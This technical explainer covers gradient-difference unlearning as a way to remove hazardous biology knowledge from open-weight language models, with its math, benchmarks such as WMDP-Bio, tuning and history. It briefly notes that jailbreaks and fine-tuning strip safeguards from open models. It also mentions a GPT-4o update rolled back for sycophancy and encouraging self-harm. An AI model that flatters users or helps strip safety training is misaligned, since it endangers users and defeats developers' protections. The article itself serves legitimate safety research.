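# Gradient-difference unlearning (GradDiff) and the removal of hazardous biology knowledge from open-weight language models

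## What is unlearning, and why try it on open-weight models?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has certain knowledge, without training a new model from scratch. Gradient difference (GradDiff) is one of the simplest ways to do this to a language model. A developer trains the model a little further so that it gets worse on one collection of texts while staying good on another. Researchers have tried GradDiff and several other methods on knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. Open-weight models are the hard case, because anyone can download their parameters, or weights (the billions of numbers that make up a model), run the model and train it further.

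### How a language model learns

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a decent model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the other 0.1 over all the other tokens. To write, the model picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

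Training uses a measure of how bad a prediction was, usually the cross-entropy loss. This is the negative natural logarithm, −ln(p), of the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gave it 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. The loss is zero for a perfect prediction and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The lack of an upper limit does no harm in ordinary training, which only pushes the loss down, but it matters when someone pushes the loss up.

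The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, each giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. A gradient step moves every parameter a small distance against its slope. Suppose one parameter is 0.500, its slope is 2, and the developer has chosen a step size of 0.001. The new value is 0.500 − 0.001 × 2 = 0.498, and the loss falls by roughly 0.004. Pretraining repeats this step a very large number of times, over trillions of tokens of text. Fine-tuning takes more of these steps after pretraining, on a much smaller collection of text. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the step, so the parameter in the example would move to 0.502 and the loss would rise.

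This arithmetic doesn't refer to facts or topics. No block of parameters holds only virology, which is why removing virology is a research problem.

### Why the safeguard has to be in the weights

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can rely mostly on safeguards outside the model. It can filter users' questions and the model's answers, watch accounts for signs of misuse, and ban people. If those safeguards fail, it can withdraw the model.

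*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that very few of the safeguards around a closed model still work once its weights are published. A filter is a separate program, and whoever runs the model can leave it off. The developer also cannot monitor use centrally or recall a bad release. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside evaluators found it excessively sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and nobody can recall those copies.

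Developers also build a safeguard into the model itself by training it to refuse harmful requests. But the model still has the knowledge, and a user can get at it with a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the refusal) or by fine-tuning the model to stop refusing. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) similarly states that fine-tuning can often cheaply undo protections added after pretraining, though the effort required varies and is not always clear in advance.

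This matters more now that open models are both capable and popular. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July 2026 estimate from the AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. The lag in biology could be different. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, reports that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight.

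A developer about to publish a model's weights has to consider what the model could do after a stranger has modified it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the result with other models. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even this version fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level, and that the finding contributed to the decision to release. If a test like this does reveal a problem, the developer still needs a way to fix it.

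Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a successful jailbreak cannot bring out knowledge the model lacks. Removing the knowledge before release would also keep it from passing unnoticed into the many models that other people build on the original. But Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for closed models, where the developer keeps the weights, and they said that their own method does not stop someone from retraining the knowledge into an open one. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic goal is to make this difficult enough. By that standard, unlearning is worth trying on an open-weight model if it makes misuse harder by a useful amount and leaves a model that people still want to use.

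### What counts as forgetting

Any method of this kind needs two collections of texts. The developer trains the model to do worse on the forget set and to keep performing well on the retain set.

In the original version of the problem, both sets come from the model's own training data. Interest in unlearning grew out of privacy law, in particular the "right to be forgotten" in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. If a person asks a company to delete their records, the company may also have to deal with a model already trained on them. *On the Limitations and Prospects of Machine Unlearning for Generative AI* (2024) gives the standard formal goal, called exact unlearning, which is to produce a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on everything except the forget set.

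The obvious way to make a model unlearn data is to delete the records and retrain without them. Researchers call this the gold standard, but it is often prohibitively expensive for a large language model. Some procedures also guarantee that the deleted records no longer influence the model, but require less retraining. Approximate methods give up that guarantee and adjust the existing model in the hope that it will behave much like the retrained one.

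Exact unlearning makes sense when someone can identify the documents to remove. It suits hazardous biology poorly because the relevant knowledge is scattered over textbooks, journal articles and web pages, most of them harmless individually, and a model also infers things from what it has read. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that removal in the strict sense applies only to discrete pieces of training data, not to a general ability that a model has picked up across many sources, such as knowing how to synthesize a toxic molecule. Even fully retraining the model with a given list of documents left out would not guarantee that the ability was gone, because the model might piece it together from the remaining documents.

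Developers who apply unlearning to hazardous biology are therefore trying to suppress a capability. They want the model to fail at a certain kind of question, whichever texts taught it the answers, and they judge success by how the model behaves afterwards. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, uses the word "suppression" differently. It classifies methods by their intended effect, and counts those that use gradient ascent to change the parameters as removal and those that merely keep the model from producing the unwanted output as suppression. GradDiff is a removal method by this definition, although full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee, according to the survey. A model that fails a biology test after GradDiff has lost the ability to pass that test, but the test does not show whether the knowledge has left the weights.

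With this change of goal, the forget set becomes a sample of a whole field rather than a list of the data to delete, and the developer hopes that forgetting will spread from the sample to the rest of the field. Li and colleagues built their forget set from papers in PubMed, the database of biomedical literature, choosing the ones their question writers had drawn on. They did not let unlearning methods train on the test questions. For the retain set they gathered general biology papers, leaving out anything in the forget set and anything that matched keywords from the hazardous topics.

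In their main experiments, they replaced that retain set with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because their method worked better when the forget and retain sets had little in common. Training on closely related biology tended to teach the model the forgotten material again. However, general encyclopedia text gives a method almost no information about where ordinary virology ends and the hazardous part begins.

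These collections can be small. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods, including GradDiff, using 1,600 passages from the biology forget set and up to 1,600 from Wikitext, each at most 512 tokens long. Each set therefore contained at most about 820,000 tokens, compared with the trillions used in pretraining.

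### How researchers measure the result

The standard test of hazardous biology knowledge is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of Li and colleagues' Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. A consortium of academics and technical consultants wrote the benchmark, including people from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. It cost more than $200,000 to develop and has 3,668 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 of these questions, each with four answer choices, down from 1,520 in an earlier version. In April 2024 the developers removed some biology questions that had too little potential for misuse, according to the project notes mirrored on ecosyste.ms, so scores from before and after that date are not strictly comparable.

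The benchmark is a proxy because a public exam on how to make a weapon would itself be a hazard. The writers instead looked for questions about knowledge that is more specialised than general biology but less dangerous than weapons instructions. These questions cover topics that lead up to the dangerous knowledge, are closely related to it or form part of it. The writers hoped that a model that lost this knowledge would also lose much of what depends on it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. Two additional experts then judged whether each biology question was too sensitive to publish, and outside lawyers reviewed the benchmark against US export controls.

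To score a model, the software compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D after each question and counts the most probable letter as the model's answer. Random guessing scores 25% on average, and over 1,273 questions a guesser would usually score between about 22.5% and 27.5%, so a model that scores 27% may well have none of the knowledge tested. Models start far above that range. Li and colleagues measured 63.7% for Zephyr-7B and 75.3% for Yi-34B, both open-weight, and 82.2% for GPT-4.

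Li and colleagues note that a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. They argue that a low score probably means the model lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need. But a badly damaged model also scores about 25%, the same as one that has forgotten only the hazardous knowledge. The software only compares four answer letters, so it extracts an answer from any model, even one that can no longer write a sentence.

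For this reason, researchers report tests of general ability alongside WMDP-Bio. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, shows whether general knowledge survives. Its subjects include college biology and virology, so it can also detect damage to knowledge close to the target. AGIEval is another multiple-choice test of general ability. Like WMDP-Bio, both tests only require a model to pick letters, so they can miss a loss of the ability to write.

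MT-Bench covers that gap. The model answers open questions in a conversation of several turns, and a grader scores its answers out of 10. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 as the grader. When they applied SCRUB, an unlearning method from 2023, to Zephyr-7B, the model's MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 51.2%, while its MT-Bench score fell from 7.33 to 1.43. The loss would have seemed tolerable from the multiple-choice results alone, even though the model could barely hold a conversation.

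Che and colleagues fold all four tests into one number. They first average the general tests, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with a weight of one quarter for MMLU, one quarter for AGIEval and one half for MT-Bench, because only MT-Bench measures fluency. The unlearning score is then:

(drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy − drop in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − 0.25)

An untouched model scores 0, and a model that falls to guessing on WMDP-Bio but loses nothing else scores 1. Suppose a model starts at 0.70 on WMDP-Bio and 0.65 on general ability. If unlearning lowers these to 0.30 and 0.60, the score is (0.40 − 0.05) ÷ 0.45, or about 0.78. If it lowers them to 0.25 and 0.20, the model has forgotten everything WMDP-Bio tests, but the score is 0 because general ability fell by the same amount.

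## How does gradient difference work?

Gradient difference combines the loss on the retain set and the loss on the forget set into one quantity, which training then makes as small as it can:

L(θ) = L_retain(θ) − β · L_forget(θ)

The symbol θ (theta) stands for all the model's parameters. L_retain(θ) is the model's average cross-entropy loss on the retain set, and L_forget(θ) is its average cross-entropy loss on the forget set. The forget weight β (beta) is a positive number that the developer picks. Because the forget loss is subtracted, L falls when the model gets better at predicting retain text or worse at predicting forget text. At β = 1, a rise of 1 in the forget loss lowers L as much as a fall of 1 in the retain loss. At β = 14, the value Che and colleagues used for hazardous biology, it lowers L as much as a fall of 14 in the retain loss.

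Many papers leave β out. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng et al., 2024), a benchmark in which a model has to forget fictional authors, subtracts one loss from the other, which is equivalent to setting β = 1. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) does the same.

Papers use different names for the gradient difference loss. Researchers usually credit it to a 2022 paper by Liu, Liu and Stone, and most now call it GradDiff. *Unlearning as multi-task optimization* (Bu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses GDiff for this loss and GD for ordinary gradient descent on the retain set alone, which involves no unlearning. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) uses GD for the whole gradient difference loss, so anyone comparing results across papers has to check what GD stands for. In *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026), Xiao, Li and colleagues write GA+GD, for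 gradient ascent plus gradient descent, and treat it as equivalent to GradDiff. They also attach "+GD" to other forget losses, so their NPO+GD is a different method. NPO, or negative preference optimization, is a forget loss whose push weakens as the model forgets. GA alone means gradient ascent on the forget set with no retain term.

### The update rule

To minimise L, the training software needs its gradient. The slope of a difference is the difference of the slopes. If g_r is the gradient of the retain loss and g_f is the gradient of the forget loss, the gradient of L is therefore g_r − β·g_f. A gradient step moves the parameters against this, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η (eta), which is another name for the step size:

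θ ← θ − η(g_r − β·g_f)

The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old θ. Multiplying out the right side gives θ − η·g_r + ηβ·g_f. The −η·g_r term is an ordinary training step on the retain set, and the +ηβ·g_f term is a gradient ascent step on the forget set with a learning rate β times as large.

Computing both losses over the full sets at every step would be slow, so the software estimates them from small samples called batches. Xiao and colleagues write out the general loop. For GradDiff, one training step goes like this:

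1. Draw a batch of texts from the forget set and another from the retain set.
2. Run the model on both batches and compute the average loss on each.
3. Find the gradients g_f and g_r by backpropagation, the standard procedure for getting every parameter's slope in one backward pass through the model.
4. Combine them into g_r − β·g_f.
5. Multiply the combined gradient by η and subtract the result from the parameters.
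6. Check the stopping rule, then either stop or return to step 1.

Software can also subtract the two losses first and backpropagate once, which gives the same combined gradient. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared code library for unlearning methods and tests, loads forget and retain batches together for this purpose. Maini and colleagues draw one random retain example for every forget example, which keeps the computation proportional to the size of the forget set. In a variant that *UNO* (2025) calls ascent-descent, the two kinds of step alternate. Alternating them doesn't protect the model from losing what it should keep either.

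Most implementations also use an optimiser such as AdamW instead of the plain step. AdamW rescales each parameter's step using running averages of its recent gradients, so the update's direction differs somewhat from the formula's and the arithmetic below is only approximate.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters, with g_f = (3, 1), g_r = (1, 2) and η = 0.1. At β = 1 the combined gradient is (1 − 3, 2 − 1) = (−2, 1), so the step changes the parameters by (0.2, −0.1). To first order (treating the slopes as constant over the step), a loss changes by the sum of each slope times the change in its parameter. The forget loss rises by 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the model gets worse on the forget set, while the retain loss changes by 1 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.

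Other values of β give different results:

| β | Change in parameters | Change in forget loss | Change in retain loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (−0.1, −0.2) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | (0.05, −0.15) | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | (0.2, −0.1) | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| 14 | (4.1, 1.2) | +13.5 | +6.5 |

When β, the weight on the ascent term, is 0, GradDiff is ordinary training on the retain set. The forget loss falls too, because the two gradients point partly the same way and learning to predict retain text also helps the model predict forget text. The ascent term has to outweigh this effect before the model forgets anything. Above β = 1, it also damages the model's performance on the retain set.

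The general condition uses the dot product g_f·g_r, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Here it is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. The squared lengths of the gradients are |g_f|² = 10 and |g_r|² = 5. Putting the update rule into the first-order formula gives:

change in forget loss ≈ η(β·|g_f|² − g_f·g_r)

change in retain loss ≈ η(β·(g_f·g_r) − |g_r|²)

The forget loss rises only if β is greater than g_f·g_r ÷ |g_f|², which is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5. The retain loss does not rise as long as β is at most |g_r|² ÷ (g_f·g_r), which is 5 ÷ 5 = 1. So when β is above 0.5 and at most 1, the forget loss rises and the retain loss does not. Bu and colleagues require essentially the same two conditions at every step, and design a normalised version of GradDiff to meet them.

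When the dot product is positive, a window of this kind exists unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction. The upper end of the window is 1/cosine² times the lower end, where the cosine is that of the angle between the gradients. In the example the cosine is about 0.71, so the upper end is twice the lower. The window narrows as the cosine approaches 1. It closes when the cosine reaches 1 and the gradients point in the same direction, because every step that raises the forget loss then also raises the retain loss.

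If the gradients are at right angles, their dot product is zero and neither term affects the other's loss, so any positive β raises the forget loss and lowers the retain loss. If the angle between them is greater than 90 degrees, the dot product is negative. Training on retain text then also raises the forget loss, and ascent on forget text also lowers the retain loss, so any positive β has the same effect.

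Real gradients seem to overlap, though less than in the example. Xiao and colleagues tracked them over 100 steps of GradDiff on the cybersecurity part of WMDP and found an average cosine of 0.40 between g_f and g_r (they report −0.40 because they flip the sign of the forget loss). At that cosine, the upper end of the window is about six times the lower end. If the two gradients were equally long, the window would run from 0.4 to 2.5. For β = 14 to fall inside it, the retain gradient would have to be at least 5.6 times as long as the forget gradient. This is only a rough guide to biology, where the cosine may be different.

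A step inside the window can still damage the model on text unlike anything in the retain batch, because the condition covers only that batch. The condition also assumes a small step. In the example, the parameters move about 4.3 at β = 14, compared with 0.22 at β = 1. The slopes in a real network would change a lot over the larger distance, so the +6.5 is not a reliable prediction of the damage.

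### How developers choose the weight

Papers write the weights on the two losses differently. Dorna and colleagues put a weight γ on the forget loss and a weight α on the retain loss. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) puts a weight λ on the retain loss only. Bu and colleagues weight the retain loss by c and the forget loss by 1 − c.

These formulations all describe the same family of updates. Multiplying the whole objective by a constant only changes the step size, which the developer can undo with the learning rate, so only the ratio of the forget weight to the retain weight matters. That ratio is β = γ/α = 1/λ = (1 − c)/c. A forget weight β of 14 is equivalent to a retain weight λ of about 0.07.

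Developers find the ratio by trial and error. For several related methods on WMDP, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) fixes the forget weight at 1 and searches for the retain weight that gives the best combination of WMDP and MMLU scores. Xiao and colleagues start with both weights at 1 and vary each between 0.1 and 1 where necessary, so the ratio, β, can range from 0.1 to 10. They first tune the methods to forget about equally, then compare how much general ability each model has left. This order is sensible because any method can appear to preserve general ability if it forgets very little.

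β = 14 is surprisingly high next to these values, especially as *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* notes that the ascent term tends to dominate the updates anyway. Che and colleagues tuned their settings to make forgetting gradual and the final unlearning score high. The large β may partly reflect the rest of their set-up. The same β can also have different effects in different code. For example, a program that averages the loss over tokens will treat long forget passages differently from one that sums it over each passage.

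### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and the optimiser

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to some or all of the model's weight matrices (the grids of numbers that hold most of its parameters). For a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the model uses W + s·BA in place of W, where s is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are thin matrices. B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The number r is called the rank.

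W has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, A and B together have about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Che and colleagues used rank 256 for GradDiff on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. For a matrix of this size, rank 256 gives about 2.1 million trainable entries, an eighth of the number in W, which allows a substantial change to W. After training, the developer can permanently add s·BA to W and publish a model that has no separate part for a user to remove.

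LoRA mainly saves memory, because the optimiser keeps running averages only for the parameters it trains. It also affects the unlearning, because the gradients g_f and g_r contain slopes only for those parameters. This can change the angle between the gradients, and with it the window for β.

A developer can restrict the updates in other ways. In *SIMU*, Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025) trained only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and the neurons most responsible for the model's answers on the forget set. They did this with an optimiser that uses estimates of curvature, which is how quickly the slopes change.

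On TOFU, the Llama-2-7B model started with about 85% exact matches on both forget and retain questions. After GradDiff with an ordinary optimiser, it scored 72.75% on the forget questions and 76.5% on the retain questions. With the same loss and the curvature-based optimiser, it scored 10.25% and 72.25%. Adding the restriction on neurons gave 20% and 78%. More aggressive settings might have made the ordinary optimiser forget more, but the comparison shows that developers using the same GradDiff loss can get very different amounts of forgetting, depending on how they apply it.

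### When to stop

Ordinary fine-tuning slows as the loss nears a minimum. The GradDiff objective has no minimum, because the forget loss can grow without limit, so in practice the resulting model depends heavily on when training stops. Bu and colleagues restate a theorem that, for any fixed c strictly between 0 and 1, a model that minimises the weighted loss is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model does better on one loss without doing worse on the other. They point out that such a model may still be useless, since one that remembers both sets perfectly also qualifies. The theorem may not even apply to GradDiff, because there may be no minimising model when the forget loss is unlimited.

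The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of steps. Xiao and colleagues used 100 by default on WMDP. Maini and colleagues made five passes through the forget set. Their largest forget set has 400 question-and-answer pairs, so at 32 pairs per step this took about 63 steps. Che and colleagues saved eight checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages), spaced evenly through training, and reported the one with the highest unlearning score. Choosing a checkpoint with the same test that produces the final result slightly inflates a method's score, but they did this for all the methods they trained.

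Saving checkpoints is useful because further training does not always mean further forgetting. When Maini and colleagues used GradDiff on Llama-2-7B, the model's performance on other material first dropped sharply while forgetting improved. Later, that performance gradually recovered and some of the forgetting faded.

Yao, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models*, suggest setting a target for unlearning with documents that the model has never seen, from the same field as the forget set. A model retrained without the forget set should predict it about as well as the original model predicts these unseen documents. In their experiment with 2,000 files of computer code, the original model's accuracy was 80.65% on the forget set and 72.91% on unseen code, so unlearning should lower accuracy on the forget set to about 73%. For 500 scientific papers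 from arXiv, the figures were 69.02% and 68.98%, so by this measure there was almost nothing to unlearn.

Raising the forget loss to the model's loss on comparable unseen text is suitable for a deletion request, but it is far too weak a target for hazardous biology. A model that knows virology also predicts unseen virology papers well, so the forget loss has to rise well beyond the loss on those papers.

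A stopping rule can also protect general ability. *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) monitors perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on separate text. If perplexity rises above its original level, the procedure trains the model on retain text until perplexity returns to that level.

### What to put in the retain set

The retain loss measures only how well the model predicts the texts in the retain set. The developer hopes that if the model still predicts these well, it has kept the rest of its knowledge too. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) says that the model loses more knowledge outside the retain set as training goes on, and *LUME* (2025) notes that how well GradDiff preserves performance depends on the size of that set.

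The content of the retain text also matters. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) used GradDiff to make a small Llama model forget the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, once with an older training set and once with a new one. The original model scored 51.1% on questions it was supposed to keep answering. It scored 23.8% after unlearning with the older set and 45.2% with the new one. The new set's retain text included questions about related topics such as other shuttle missions, questions about other uses of the word "Challenger", and similarly worded questions about unrelated things. Forgetting improved too, as the share of target facts that at least one test question could still draw out fell from 16% to 4%. The new set also had different forget questions, so the retain text may not account for all of the improvement.

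This seems to conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, who did better with Wikipedia articles than with general biology papers. But they used their own method, RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations on hazardous text instead of raising the loss on that text. RMU was also the exception in the experiment by Peleg and colleagues, where the new training set didn't improve its removal of knowledge over the old one. Closely related retain text could therefore suit GradDiff even though it didn't suit RMU.

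Evidence is mixed on whether the retain text should come from the same field as the forget set. Yao and colleagues found GradDiff less sensitive to its settings when it did. But in their experiment with code, same-field retain text cut the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 16.46% to 2.44%, while general retain text cut it only to 14.63%. Writing questions on either side of the boundary is also much easier for a single historical event than for hazardous biology.

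### Replacing the retain loss with a KL term

A common variant of GradDiff replaces the retain loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. At each position in a retain text, the software computes p·ln(p/q) for every token in the vocabulary and adds up the results, where p is the probability the original model gives to that token coming next and q is the probability from the model in training. The total is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the model in training gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23.

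The ordinary retain loss rewards the model for getting better at the retain text, while the KL term rewards it for staying the same. In Yao and colleagues' code experiment with general retain text, perplexity on the retain set fell from 9.24 to 9.00 under the ordinary loss and rose to 9.31 under the KL term.

The KL term has no effect on the first training step. The model being trained is still identical to the original, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. That step is pure gradient ascent, and the retain term starts to counteract the ascent only after the model has begun to drift. The KL variant also needs the original model's probabilities, which usually means running the original on every retain batch as well.

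### What it costs

Yao and colleagues estimate that the seven unlearning methods they tested, including gradient ascent combined with descent, are over 100,000 times more computationally efficient than retraining. Che and colleagues' unlearning also used far less text than pretraining, since a single trillion tokens of pretraining is at least 600,000 times as much text as their two datasets combined. Lee and colleagues put the labelled data that standard unlearning methods needed in their experiments at less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

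A GradDiff step takes roughly twice as much computation as a gradient ascent step on the same forget batch, because the model also has to process a retain batch. Small jobs are still quick, and *GROM* (2026) lists 2.4 minutes for a GradDiff run on a small forget set. Larger models mainly need more memory. Dorna and colleagues say that training or unlearning with models of at least 8 billion parameters often takes several high-end GPUs.

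The developer usually needs more than one run to try different values of β, the learning rate and the number of steps, and has to test each resulting model. Bu and colleagues found that unlearning methods are usually sensitive to the learning rate, so skipping this search is risky. But Yao and colleagues estimate that even a thousand runs would take at most about 1% of the computing needed to retrain the model once.

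## Where did the method come from?

Gradient difference came from research on deleting personal data from trained models. By 2023 researchers had combined gradient ascent with a retain loss in image classifiers, and in January 2024 the TOFU benchmark applied this combination to language models under the name "Gradient Difference". Papers routinely credit the method to a 2022 paper that describes a different method.

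### From deleting records to gradient ascent

*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) traces the term "unlearning", and the goal of matching a model never trained on the deleted data, to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Privacy laws then created a practical need for unlearning. *Machine Unlearning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) lists such laws in the EU, Canada and California.

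One substitute for retraining that needed less compute was to adjust the model's weights to increase its loss on the deleted examples, the reverse of normal training. Researchers working on image classifiers called this NegGrad, for "negative gradient".

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, applied the same idea to language models. They targeted 200-token passages that GPT-Neo, a family of small open-weight models, had memorised from its training data. They counted the passages as forgotten once the model could reproduce them no better than text it had not been trained on.

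The damage depended on the size of the model and the number of passages forgotten at once. When the largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, forgot 32 passages at once, its average accuracy on nine tests fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, fell from 43.4% to 39.9%, and its score on dialogue tasks fell from 9.4 to 2.6. Forgetting 128 passages at once did substantial harm at every size, but forgetting them in four successive groups of 32 did almost none.

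The loss of accuracy also depended on the kind of text being forgotten. Jang and colleagues ran ten passes of gradient ascent on eight passages at a time, using the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points for company e-mails, 2.8 for biomedical papers from PubMed Central and 4.5 for patents. They suggest that forgetting highly patterned text, such as lists of e-mails, reduces accuracy less than forgetting ordinary prose. Biomedical papers, which Li and colleagues later used as their forget set for hazardous biology, caused the second-largest drop of the eight kinds of text tested.

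### Adding the retain loss

Plain gradient ascent does nothing to protect the rest of the model, so Kurmanji and colleagues trained image classifiers with ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set at the same time. They called this NegGrad+ and presented it as their own improvement on NegGrad. Its loss is the same as GradDiff's, apart from a constant factor. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) also used it as a baseline, so the combination of ascent and descent was published before TOFU.

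Kurmanji and colleagues gave the forget loss very little weight. They weighted the retain loss at 0.95 and the forget loss at 0.05 in their small experiments, and at 0.9999 and 0.0001 in their larger ones, because training quickly diverged if the retain weight was too small. These settings correspond to a forget weight β of about 0.05 and 0.0001, compared with the 14 that Che and colleagues used for biology. The models and data were very different, but the gap shows that a developer can infer little about the right β for one setting from the value used in another.

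NegGrad+ was a respectable baseline, but in one experiment it reduced error much less than SCRUB, the main method Kurmanji and colleagues proposed. They swapped the labels on 50 images from each of two classes, trained a classifier on the resulting data, and then tried to make it forget the mislabelled images. The classifier's error on the two classes was 56.0% before unlearning, 47.5% after NegGrad+, and 19.0% after SCRUB. Retraining without the mislabelled images gave 24.0%.

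In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) tried to stop language models from giving harmful answers. They first used gradient ascent alone on OPT-1.3B, a small open-weight model. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful answers had risen above 60, but the model still produced harmful text. After about 1,000 batches, it no longer did, but it also answered ordinary questions with nonsense.

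Yao, Xu and Liu found that ordinary cross-entropy loss on normal text did not preserve performance well, so they used a KL term instead. In effect, they had rejected GradDiff's retain loss before GradDiff had that name. With gradient ascent and the KL term, the share of harmful answers fell from 47% to 1% on the prompts used for unlearning, and from 53% to 3% on new ones. Most replies to harmful prompts were blank or meaningless, which the researchers accepted because they had given the model no good answers to learn from.

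They also treated their harmful answers as examples of a general concept rather than as records to delete. Developers later used forget sets of hazardous biology in the same way.

### What Liu, Liu and Stone proposed

Maini and colleagues credited Gradient Difference to *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and Stone, 2022). *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, *LUME* and *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (April 2026) did the same. But no equation in the 2022 paper subtracts a forget loss from a retain loss.

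The paper is about systems that learn a series of tasks and may later have to forget some of them. One of its examples is a household robot that helps its owner through a medical treatment, which the owner later wants to keep private. The user marks each task as permanent or temporary. The proposed method, CLPU-DER++, handles a temporary task like this:

1. Copy the main network and train the copy on the new task, along with stored examples from earlier tasks. The main network stays as it was.
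2. Store a small sample of the new task's data.
3. If the user decides to keep the task, train the main network to reproduce the copy's outputs on that sample, then delete the copy.
4. If the user wants the task forgotten, delete the copy and the sample.

Forgetting is exact because the main network never learned the task, but each temporary task requires a full extra network. The method also requires knowing in advance what might need to be forgotten, so it can't remove biology knowledge that a language model has already learned in pretraining.

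The nearest thing to GradDiff in the paper is a pair of baselines that Liu and colleagues adapted from existing continual-learning methods. Both train the model on stored examples of the tasks to keep, while pushing its predictions on the forgotten task towards equal probabilities for all classes. Like GradDiff, they combine a forget term with a retain term, but training can reach equal probabilities, whereas GradDiff's gradient ascent has no such end point.

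Liu and colleagues also released code, which could contain a loss that their paper omits. Judging by the paper's text alone, the usual credit is wrong. NegGrad+ is a better candidate for the origin of the loss, although the idea is simple enough that someone may have used it earlier. Maini and colleagues also cite the NegGrad+ paper, but for other points.

### A warning about making the model too wrong

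Liu and colleagues argue against one of GradDiff's aims. They object that a 2021 method called Learning with Selective Forgetting (LSF), which tries to make a model as wrong as possible on deleted data, can reveal the deletion. For example, if learning task B also helps with task A, a model that has learned B but never A should do better than chance on A. If it guesses at random instead, an observer can infer that it once learned A and that someone made it forget.

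To test for such traces, they used four image-classification benchmarks, each with five tasks. One group of networks learned all five tasks and then forgot two, while a comparison group never learned those two. If forgetting leaves no trace, the two groups should differ no more than the comparison networks differ among themselves.

On a benchmark of handwritten digits with scrambled pixels, the comparison networks for LSF differed from one another by an average of 0.06 in their predictions on the forgotten tasks. They differed from the networks that had forgotten with LSF by an average of 0.49, and every one of these differences fell outside the range found among the comparison networks. For CLPU-DER++, the corresponding averages were 0.10 and 0.09, and 96% of the differences between the two groups fell within the range.

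LSF left a clear trace, but the experiment doesn't establish that its high error was the cause. Every method on this benchmark that kept all its tasks in a single network did just as badly on the last measure, including those pushed towards equal probabilities.

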